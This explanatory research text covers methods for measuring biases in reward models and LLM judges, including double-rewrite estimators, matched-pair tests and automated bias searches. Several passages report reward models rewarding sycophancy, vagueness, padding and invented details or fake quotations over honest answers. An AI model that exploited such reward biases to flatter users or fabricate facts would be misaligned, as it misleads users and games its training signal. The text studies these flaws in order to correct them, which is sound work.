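A survey that lists a candidate as a Democrat tells respondents the candidate's party, so they don't have to guess it, but a researcher who makes an answer correct has not told anyone that it is correct. Annotators who cannot check the answer may still take a hedge as a sign that it is wrong, and a reward model trained on their choices may score the hedged answer lower. Part of the 1.4 points that a correct answer loses when it hedges could therefore be a penalty for seeming wrong, even though the design holds correctness fixed.

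The relevant effect of length depends on how the assistant's answers change during training. If it learns to pad them without covering anything new, thoroughness stays the same and the relevant effect is 0.2. If its longer answers also cover more, the total effect of 0.6 is more relevant.

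## Changing one attribute of a text and nothing else

A survey researcher can change an imaginary candidate's age and nothing else, but adding a compliment to an answer also lengthens it and may change the tone of what follows. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also correct a spelling mistake or drop a detail, and the reward model's new score reflects all of these changes.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect edits of this kind as intractable to generate and uses LLM rewrites as approximations. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) also use imperfect rewrites, but in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) they try to remove the errors from the estimate by having an LLM rewrite each answer twice.

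### From the naive contrast to the second rewrite

Suppose a researcher has some answers that are flattering and some that are not, and wants to know how flattery affects the score. The naive estimate is the average score of the flattering answers minus the average score of the others. In the invented reward model of the previous section, flattery adds 0.4 points, and correctness adds 3.0 to an unhedged answer. If 90 per cent of the flattering answers are correct and only 60 per cent of the others are, the naive estimate is 0.4 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 1.3, more than three times the real effect.

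A researcher can reduce this confounding by having an LLM add flattery to each plain answer, then comparing the new score with the old one. This keeps the prompt the same and the content roughly the same. But LLMs tend to tidy what they rewrite, and only the flattering version has been rewritten, so the change in score may partly reflect the tidying.

Reber and colleagues print an example from ELI5, a collection of explanations from the forum Reddit. The answer begins "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", without a capital letter, and ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scored it 0.117. When GPT-4o made the answer longer, the score rose to 0.155. If we compared only these two scores, we would attribute the whole increase of 0.038 to length, although GPT-4o had also turned the post into well-formed sentences.

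GPT-4o then made the longer version short again, and this second rewrite scored 0.147. Both rewrites are tidy, and their scores differ by only 0.007, which is RATE's estimate of the effect of length on this answer. The other 0.031 came from changes that remained after the shortening.

Write Re(y, 1) for answer y rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) for the same answer rewritten to lack it. The estimated effect is

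- r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an answer that lacks the attribute at the start;
- r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) for an answer that has it at the start.

Neither formula uses the score of the original answer. Averaging the first over all answers without the attribute gives the effect on the untreated, a term from medical trials, and averaging the second over all answers with the attribute gives the effect on the treated. The effect on all answers is the average of these two effects, weighted by the number of answers in each group. This overall effect is an AMCE whose weights come from the collection of answers instead of a design.

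The effects on the treated and the untreated can differ widely, for example if an assistant's hedged answers are mostly wrong and its other answers mostly correct. A developer who wants to remove existing hedges needs the effect on the treated, and one considering adding hedges to other answers needs the effect on the untreated.

The method also works for a pairwise LLM judge. The researcher shows it both rewrites and counts how often it picks the one with the attribute. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

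### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the properties of an answer into the target attribute, the properties the rewriter leaves alone, and those it may change by accident, such as word choice and grammar. They assume that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. They also assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the target attribute and the untouched properties, and another that depends only on the properties the rewriter may change by accident.

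Call the first part g(1) when the attribute is present and g(0) when it is absent. Call the second part e₀ in the original answer, e₁ after one rewrite and e₂ after two. For an answer that starts without the attribute, the estimates are

single rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + (e₁ − e₀)

double rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + (e₁ − e₂)

Under the first assumption, e₁ and e₂ have the same average, so they cancel over many answers, though not in each one. The original never went through the rewriter, so e₀ can have a different average. Comparing the original with a single rewrite leaves that difference in the result, however many answers the researcher collects.

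The second assumption rules out an interaction between the target attribute and anything else the rewriter changes. Flattery can still matter more on some topics than on others, because the rewriter doesn't change the topic. An LLM asked to remove the hedge from the wrong answer about *Frankenstein*, "I'm not certain, but it may have been Percy Shelley," might also change Percy to Mary if it knows the author. If it were then asked to put the hedge back, it would probably leave Mary in place.

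The invented reward model gives the original a score of −0.2, the unhedged correction 3.0 and the hedged correction 1.6. With the single rewrite, the estimated effect of hedging is −0.2 − 3.0 = −3.2, which includes the effect of correcting the answer. With the double rewrite, the estimate is 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4. That is right for a correct answer, but the original was wrong, and hedging lowers a wrong answer's score by only 0.2.

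### Tests of the method

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should hardly matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with one. One of these reviews began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064 on ArmoRM. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the new version, which began "Picture being asked by your date", scored 0.096. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it began "Imagine being asked by your date" and scored 0.095. An opening vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 0.032 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but by only 0.001 when the two rewrites are compared.

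The paper prints two other reviews with planted typos, and their double-rewrite estimates are also close to zero. But GPT-4o did not change the attribute in either. It turned "Up until" into "Until" and left "In the" as it was. When a rewriter fails to change the target, the estimate tends towards zero whatever the real effect is, so these two reviews are weak evidence of whether the method works.

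Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier that scores how positive a film review is, so length should have almost no effect on the score. The researchers assembled eleven sets of about 9,100 reviews and raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50 per cent in the first set to 100 per cent in the last. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew as length and positivity became more closely tied, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tied helpfulness to complexity in 5,148 responses scored by ArmoRM. These tests show that RATE is robust to confounding in the original texts, but they are less informative about confounding that the rewriter introduces, because a rewriter that makes the same unwanted change in every set could produce a stable but wrong estimate.

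On real reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. One of the models, FsfairX, had a reputation for favouring long answers. The naive estimate appeared to confirm this, but RATE's estimate was smaller. The developers of a second model, OffsetBias, tried to correct FsfairX's biases. By RATE's estimate, they removed the remaining preference for length, but their model now penalised complexity.

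The single and double rewrites also disagreed substantially with each other. The paper prints eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers with their ArmoRM scores, which range from 0.08 to 0.14 for the originals. They give these estimates of the effect of length:

| Method | Four short answers | Four long answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive contrast | | | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
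| Double rewrite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Reber and colleagues report a large gap between the two rewriting methods on the full dataset too.

A lower estimate is not always a better one. One response in the helpfulness data summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. When GPT-4o was asked to make it less helpful, it reduced the response to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, it wrote a request for more details about the pills, which scored 0.040. The first rewrite had deleted the information, and GPT-4o could not restore it, partly because the researchers hadn't shown it the user's prompt. They acknowledge that this omission could cause problems for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

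For the seven helpful responses that the paper prints, the estimated average effect of helpfulness is 0.038 with a single rewrite and almost exactly zero with a double rewrite. The second estimate could be near zero because the reward model ignores helpfulness or because the rewriter fails to make the responses helpful again. Some of the gap between the naive and RATE estimates for helpfulness may therefore come from failed rewrites rather than confounding.

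### Errors that reverse with the rewrite

RATE's first assumption fails when the rewriter makes one kind of accidental change while adding the attribute and the opposite change while removing it. For example, suppose an LLM adds flattery to a short, correct, unhedged answer without any, which scores 3.0 in the invented reward model. The flattery raises the score by 0.4, and in half of the attempts the LLM also pads the answer enough to count as long, which raises it by another 0.6. The average score is then 3.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.7. If removing the flattery also removes the padding, the score returns to 3.0, and the single and double rewrites both give an effect of 0.7 for flattery instead of 0.4.

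The table compares this rewriter with two others. One removes the flattery but leaves the padding. The other never adds padding, but it tidies the prose of every answer it rewrites, which raises the reward by 0.3.

| What the rewriter does | Flattery added | Flattery removed again | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies every answer | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Pads half the answers and leaves the padding | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
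| Pads half the answers and later cuts the padding | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The double rewrite is right in the first two rows and wrong in the third, where it also matches the single rewrite. A researcher might take that match as a sign that the rewrites changed only the intended attribute.

A similar problem occurs in the real data. One answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable" to make the sentiment negative, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to be positive again, it restored the original claim, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, but the rewrites also make opposite factual claims.

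Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how common unrequested changes are. They gave language models 2,048 rewriting requests, each asking for changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated how much of the change was at right angles to the requested one, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718. At that value, the unrequested part of a change is slightly larger than the requested part, although the score also rises when a model changes the right attributes in the wrong proportions.

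When Chang and colleagues asked the same model for harder text without mentioning formality, it also made the text more formal. RATE could correct for a rewriter that makes every text more formal. But if the model also makes text less formal when simplifying it, RATE will count the effect of formality as an effect of difficulty. The study covers models up to 2025. Later ones may be more precise, but the larger and newer models in the study had almost as many side effects as the rest. Telling a model to change nothing else, as RATE's instructions do, did not solve the problem either.

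### Attributes that cannot be separated

Better rewriters would not remove every difficulty. A table in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length with a sentence about how exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version specifies at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. It also replaces the plain claim that exercise improves health with one about what people "may experience". It is therefore also more detailed, more technical and more hedged. Extra words always add either content or repetition. Repeating the original sentence would have added no facts, but it would have made the answer repetitive.

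Correctness can require a minimum length. A complete list of the planets has to contain eight names, so there is no profile that is both complete and four words long, and a researcher can't estimate its score. Similarly, a survey can't include a doctor who never went to college.

The researcher then has to decide what the effect of correctness should include. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* defines an ideal edit as one that changes the attribute along with anything the attribute itself affects. If a correct answer needs more words, the effect of those words on the reward is then included, which gives a total effect. The researcher can instead hold length, the mediator, fixed by comparing correct and incorrect answers of equal length and leaving out questions where this is impossible. A developer who wants to know what training will encourage probably needs the total effect, since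 an assistant that learns to give complete answers will also write the extra words. Checking whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer requires holding length fixed.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) studies the second kind of effect. It distinguishes the focal language, which expresses the attribute of interest, from the non-focal language, which is the rest of the text. To hold the rest constant, the researcher needs some description of it. A brief description may omit something that affects the score, but if the description is detailed, few pairs of texts will match on every detail and still differ in the attribute. The paper provides measures of how far an omission could distort the estimate, which are useful when no rewrite can cleanly separate two attributes.

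### The wording of the instruction

Even when an attribute can be separated from the others, "more flattering" can mean a compliment at the start, praise throughout or agreement with everything the user believes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with one way of expressing it. If these ways affect the score differently, flattery has no single effect, and the instruction determines which effect the researcher measures.

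RATE's prompt for length is to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which leaves the number of added words up to GPT-4o. A rewriter that adds 200 words will probably produce a different estimate from one that adds 20, even on the same reward model, so researchers should report the number of words added along with the effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted the double-rewrite procedure and published their instructions. For sycophancy, which in their study includes flattery, they first told GPT-4o to make the response more agreeable, for example by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. They then told it to remove language that does this. Adding language tends to lengthen a response and removing it tends to shorten it, the same pattern that makes RATE's estimates wrong in the running example. For vagueness, they anticipated this problem and asked for a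 second version about as long as the first.

Small mistakes in an instruction can also change what a study measures. In the same appendix, the instruction for removing list formatting is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, it had no reason to remove the lists, and the comparison would not have isolated the effect of formatting.

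*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses five versions of each instruction and assigns one at random to each text. This reduces dependence on one wording without running all five versions on every text. A study of a reward model could do the same and compare the estimates from the five wordings. The exact phrasing matters little if the estimates agree, but if they differ, their average describes that set of instructions and may not apply to another.

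### Checking the rewrites

The most direct check is to measure the two texts that RATE compares. The researcher first confirms that the target attribute has changed, which would have caught the reviews that still began with a vowel. Other attributes should have the same average in both sets of rewrites. In the running example, half of the flattering versions are long and none of the others are. Length adds 0.6 points, so this imbalance accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points, and subtracting it from 0.7 leaves the correct 0.4. In practice, the researcher would also have to estimate the effect of length, probably with rewrites that are themselves flawed.

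It may be easier to generate several rewrites and keep the one with the smallest side effects. Chang and colleagues found that a small Llama model with four attempts per request had a median side-effect score of 0.673, better than any larger model with one attempt. Further attempts improved the score only slowly. Selection also works only for attributes that the researcher measures, so a flattering rewrite of the right length might still be warmer or vaguer than its counterpart.

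Using several rewriters can expose errors that only one of them makes. If GPT-4o makes answers longer when it makes them more flattering and another model doesn't, the estimated effect of flattery on reward will differ between the two. But models trained on similar data may share habits, so similar estimates are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the effect of changing an attribute with the effect of harmless edits. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender altered a language model's answer 14.9 per cent of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence altered it 14.1 per cent of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. For a reward model, one could paraphrase each answer, changing about as many tokens as the flattering rewrite does, and measure how far the score moves. This shows whether the model is more sensitive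 to flattery than to rewording in general. It doesn't detect padding that accompanies the flattery, because paraphrases without flattery are unlikely to be padded in the same way.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires an effect to appear in both directions. The system proposes a reason why a reward model preferred one response to another, such as a behaviour in the winning response. An LLM then adds the behaviour to the losing response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the winning one, which should lower its score. When GPT-4o proposed the reasons and FsfairX did the scoring, adding the behaviour worked in 46 per cent of cases, removing it worked in 44 per cent, and both worked in 36 per cent. A rewriter that improves every text it edits would fail the removal test, because the score would rise when it should fall. But a rewriter that lengthens a text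 when adding flattery and shortens it when removing flattery would pass both tests if the reward model favoured length, even if the model gave no credit for flattery.

Reading the rewrites can reveal problems that no one thought to measure. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they changed the instruction. They also found that sentiment had no clear meaning in some neutral texts. For example, after two rewrites, a question about folding clothes to the same size asked about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Because of this, they decided to use only datasets in which the attribute was well defined for every text.

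Human readers can disagree about whether a rewrite changed a text's meaning, though. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, annotators agreed that rewrites rarely changed the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which ones had. The estimated effect might therefore depend on who decides which rewrites to discard. A researcher can check how much it does by calculating the effect with and without the disputed rewrites.

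## Matched-pair tests of length, flattery, vagueness and other attributes

The simplest experiment on a preference model changes one attribute at a time. A researcher writes a matched pair, two responses to one prompt that should differ only in that attribute, and records which one the model prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five attributes this way: length, structure (a list in place of paragraphs), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They also had people choose between the same responses, to compare the models' preferences with human ones.

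### Skew and miscalibration

For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 prompts and rewrote every answer twice, following the RATE procedure. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of 80,000 comparisons (the Skywork data), then scored the pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three people also picked a winner in each pair. The majority vote of the three people counted as the human preference.

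Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two percentages for each attribute:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions.

A high skew is not necessarily a fault, because people may like the attribute too. A model can also have the same skew as people without agreeing with them. If the model prefers the longer answer on five prompts out of ten and people prefer the longer answer only on the other five, both have a skew of 50 per cent, but miscalibration is 100 per cent.

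Structure had the highest skew, with the reward models preferring the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs on average. But people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6 per cent. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. The models preferred the vaguer answer in about 61 per cent of pairs, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent across all five attributes.

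The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, close to an even split, while people preferred it in only 20.9 per cent. Miscalibration, the rate at which the models and people disagreed, was above 50 per cent. Two judges who chose jargon at those rates, but independently of each other, would disagree on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5 per cent of pairs. The reward models' choices on jargon therefore gave essentially no information about what people preferred.

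In the sycophancy test, every prompt expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the rewritten answers could contain flattery as well as agreement. In the printed example, the rewritten answer compliments the user on an "insightful question". The reward models preferred the sycophantic versions less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs. These figures don't show whether the models and people were responding to agreement or to praise.

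The human preferences are themselves uncertain. The published agreement rates imply that the three annotators were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, and on 19 of 85 sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, although some of the dissenting votes here may have been for a tie. So when a reward model's preference on length differs from the majority's, the majority is often only two to one, and three other people might have reversed it. Annotators agreed most on vagueness, with 56 unanimous votes out of 98, but the annotators for that attribute were Bharadwaj and his co-authors, who knew what they were testing.

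### Why skew does not rank the attributes

These results don't establish a general ranking from structure first to jargon last, because the attributes were not all tested on the same kinds of prompts. The prompts for structure, length and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The vagueness prompts were questions about research on language processing, and the opinionated prompts for sycophancy came from GPT-4o or another source. A reward model might penalize vagueness in a recipe but not in a research summary, and the study can't test this because its vagueness set has no recipes.

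Skew also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose jargon adds 0.1 points to every answer, while a list adds 3.0 points to 80 per cent of answers and takes 1.0 point off the rest. Jargon then has a skew of 100 per cent and a list only 80 per cent, although a list raises the average score by 2.2 points and jargon by 0.1.

A conjoint design would vary all five attributes in answers to the same prompts and express their effects in the same units. The researcher would also have to state each attribute's levels, such as how many words to add.

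### Training data and retraining

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled 2,500 of the comparisons in the reward models' training data. The responses annotators chose contained lists and jargon more often than those they rejected. In the matched pairs, length correlated at −0.09 with human preference but at 0.67 with the preference of a strong reward model. Across the five attributes, the two correlations averaged −0.12 and 0.36. The researchers think reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

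Exaggeration of patterns in the training data could explain the reward models' preference for jargon, which the training data favoured. It is a less convincing explanation for length. Length had a slightly negative correlation with human preference in the training data, similar to the one in the matched pairs, so a model that exaggerated it would dislike long answers. The preference for length could instead come from confounding. If the longer answers in the training data also contained more errors, annotators might have liked the length but rejected the answers because of the errors, and a reward model could have learned both preferences. A simple correlation in the training data can't separate the two, because it doesn't hold errors constant in the way matched pairs are meant to.

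Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved:

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95 per cent interval |
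|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The new pairs always put the attribute in the losing response, so training on them can only lower the reward a model gives it. That helps when the model favors the attribute more than people do. But the reward models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining widened this gap.

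### Padding and truncation

A researcher can make a matched pair for length by padding a short answer or truncating a long one. Padding ideally adds no information, so it isolates the effect of length. Because truncation also removes information, it measures a combined preference for length and completeness.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran both tests on five LLM judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length, always at the end of a sentence. The table's padding column gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

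| LLM judge | Padding: net preference for the longer answer | Truncation: chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The padding test suggests that some of the five judges favour complete answers but show little preference for extra words, whereas the truncation test alone would suggest that all five strongly favour long answers. With 50 pairs, though, the margin of error on the padding figures can be as large as 0.28, so only the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. The judging prompt also affected the results. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

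The padding test is also flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer. A judge that prefers the original is not rewarding padding, so the figures mix preferences for padded answers with preferences for unpadded ones.

The length test by Bharadwaj and colleagues falls between padding and truncation, because the longer answers could contain new facts, as in their example about exercise. The 60.1 per cent preference for longer answers may therefore be partly a preference for extra information.

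### Choosing the list of attributes

Researchers learn only about the attributes they test, just as a railway that leaves luggage space out of its survey won't discover that passengers care about it.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) notes that most earlier work on LLM judges tested a small set of biases researchers already suspected. Those suspicions were often right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. But it also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order, which a list of familiar attributes would have missed.

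Several groups have therefore automated the search. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a system in which LLMs look for unknown biases in LLM judges. He et al. used RewardExplainer on 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and obtained six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. A study with a single hedging attribute could easily miss the effect of quantified uncertainty, because "I think so" and "about 70 per cent likely" both express uncertainty but may affect the score differently.

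Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for attributes that a reward model rewards but a capable LLM judge dislikes. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and stood in for human opinion. The search ran separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories:

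1. Six language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. An LLM reads several answers to the same prompt, ordered by score, and proposes attributes that could explain the order. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for faults in the answers that the reward model liked best.
3. Another LLM adds each proposed attribute to a sample of answers. The reward model and the judge then compare the new versions with the originals.
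4. The program keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. An LLM proposes four variations of each, and the program returns to step 3.

The search tests 320 attributes per topic. If none of them had an effect, about 16 would still appear to raise the reward at the 5 per cent significance level. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the finalists on new prompts and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. After they manually removed duplicates and attributes that people would not mind, 17 candidates from seven topics remained.

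They then tested the 17 candidates on a third set of prompts, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. To guard against the quirks of a single rewriter, they required evidence from at least two of the three. They doubled the middle of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates, and required a result below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge. Ten candidates passed.

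One of the seven failures shows why the extra rewriters were useful. On requests for TikTok ideas, long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by 0.27 and 0.99 points when the other two rewriters did. Another failure, the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", reliably added about 0.9 points, but the judge neither favored nor penalized it, so it did not count as a bias under the paper's definition.

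### Triple spaces and invented details

The strangest of the ten confirmed attributes, and one that a researcher would be unlikely to list by hand, was triple spacing between words. The search found it by accident, after a typing error in a sampled answer about politics led the LLM to propose spelling mistakes as an attribute. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward, as did the next variation, repeated words, but extra spaces raised it. On the final test prompts, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2 per cent of the time.

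The reward model also rewarded invented details. On prompts about plausible events that had never happened, adding a made-up quotation from an official or agency raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29 points. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference, so they wrote their own attribute, which added specific but subtly false details about the event. This raised the reward by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the false version in only 16 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore scored fabrications above answers that often included a statement that the claim could not be verified.

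It is less clear that the fabrication itself raised the score. To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each original answer with a single rewrite, so the measured effect includes any general improvement the rewriter made. This hardly matters for triple spacing, which leaves the words unchanged, but it matters more when the original is a bare refusal. In one printed example, the rewrite kept the refusal "I can't help with that" and added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, which lengthened the answer from five words to eighteen. Other confirmed attributes also add material to refusals, such as a quotation or a list of the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught.

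Several of the ten might therefore reflect a single preference for refusals with some further content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may be special cases of a broader bias. One could check by replacing the added content in each refusal with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the neutral sentence raised the reward just as much, neither the false quotation nor the medical advice would explain the increase.

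The search can also miss attributes. Wang and colleagues planted preferences for attributes such as section headings in a reward model to see whether an LLM would propose them. The LLM did best when a good share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a good share did not. If none of the six language models flatters the user, the LLM will see no flattery in the samples, although a later variation may arrive at it by chance.

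### Effects that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues first found the preference for triple spaces on political questions, then measured it on all 20 topics. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points for questions about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. The average across topics, weighted equally, is 0.07 points, so a researcher who reported only an AMCE over all these prompts would conclude that spacing has almost no effect on the reward.

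The effect of using a list also depends on the type of prompt. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, a list changed the reward by 0.02 points, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.14. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30 points. The difference of 2.28 points is an interaction between the format and the type of prompt. This interaction may not be a fault, since someone who asks how to change a tyre probably wants numbered steps.

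Soumik found something similar with LLM judges. He showed them the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version every time on mathematics and reasoning questions, but its net preference for formatting was only +0.25 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred formatting on factual questions and plain prose on creative writing. Each figure comes from ten questions, so the exact values are unreliable, but for every judge except GPT-4o, formatting mattered least on creative writing.

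These results also make it harder to generalise from the 89.5 per cent preference for structure, which was measured in four older reward models on questions from Chatbot Arena. A different mixture of questions could have produced a different figure.

### Trade-offs and combinations

Well-made matched pairs can show that a particular edit changes a preference model's output on a particular set of answers. For a reward model, they also show how much the score changes. With human judgements of the same pairs, researchers can also find edits that the model rewards but people dislike. Matched pairs are enough to show, for instance, that Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces in answers about politics.

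Measuring how much of one attribute compensates for another is harder. Skew can't be used for this because it doesn't measure the size of a difference. Average score differences help if they come from the same prompts. On the how-to guides, adding a list raised the reward by 2.30 points and adding emojis lowered it by 1.48. If these effects add up, an answer with both should score 0.82 points more than one with neither, but Wang and colleagues tested each format separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five attributes but not correctness, so their results cannot show whether a reward model would prefer a flattering error to a plain correct answer.

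Interactions between attributes of the answer cause a further problem. Take the invented reward model that deducts 1.4 points for a hedge in a correct answer and 0.2 for one in a wrong answer. A researcher starts with a short, correct, unhedged answer without flattery and changes one attribute at a time. This covers five of the sixteen profiles. A second reward model deducts 1.4 points for every hedge, right or wrong, and otherwise uses the same part-worths. Both models give these five profiles identical scores:

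| Profile | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answer | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Made longer | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Made flattering | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Made hedged | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Made wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Made wrong and hedged (not tested) | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Training against the first model would put little pressure on an assistant to remove the hedges from its wrong answers. The second model would penalise those hedges as heavily as hedges in correct answers. The researcher can tell the two models apart only by adding hedges to a wrong answer.

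## Experiments that vary several attributes together

A full conjoint design includes combinations such as a wrong answer with a hedge. Researchers have run full designs on language models, but with products and political candidates as the options. Experiments on reward models have mostly crossed two attributes at a time, often leaving out one of the combinations.

### Language models choosing products and candidates

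In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had three language models buy from it. Each page showed eight versions of one product, such as a stapler or a washing machine. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories. On every page they shuffled the positions, randomly varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave random products a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

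They then fitted a conditional logit, which extends the two-option formula used for reward models to eight options. A product's chance of being chosen is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products, where U adds up the contributions of the attributes. Some of the estimates are:

| Contribution to U | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
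| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| One more star in the rating | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Price (natural logarithm) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |

The coefficients imply that the "Overall Pick" badge offsets a price rise of 92 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 (e^(1.06/1.62) − 1), 65 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 138 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect.

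The formula for U has no interaction terms, so it implies that the badge offsets the same percentage price rise on a badly rated stapler as on a well rated one. The random assignment would have allowed a test of this.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published political conjoint studies with five language models in place of the human respondents. The studies covered subjects such as immigration, housing and women candidates. The researchers gave each model the demographic details of each original respondent and the same profiles to choose between. They then used linear regression to estimate AMCEs for the models and for the people, and compared the two.

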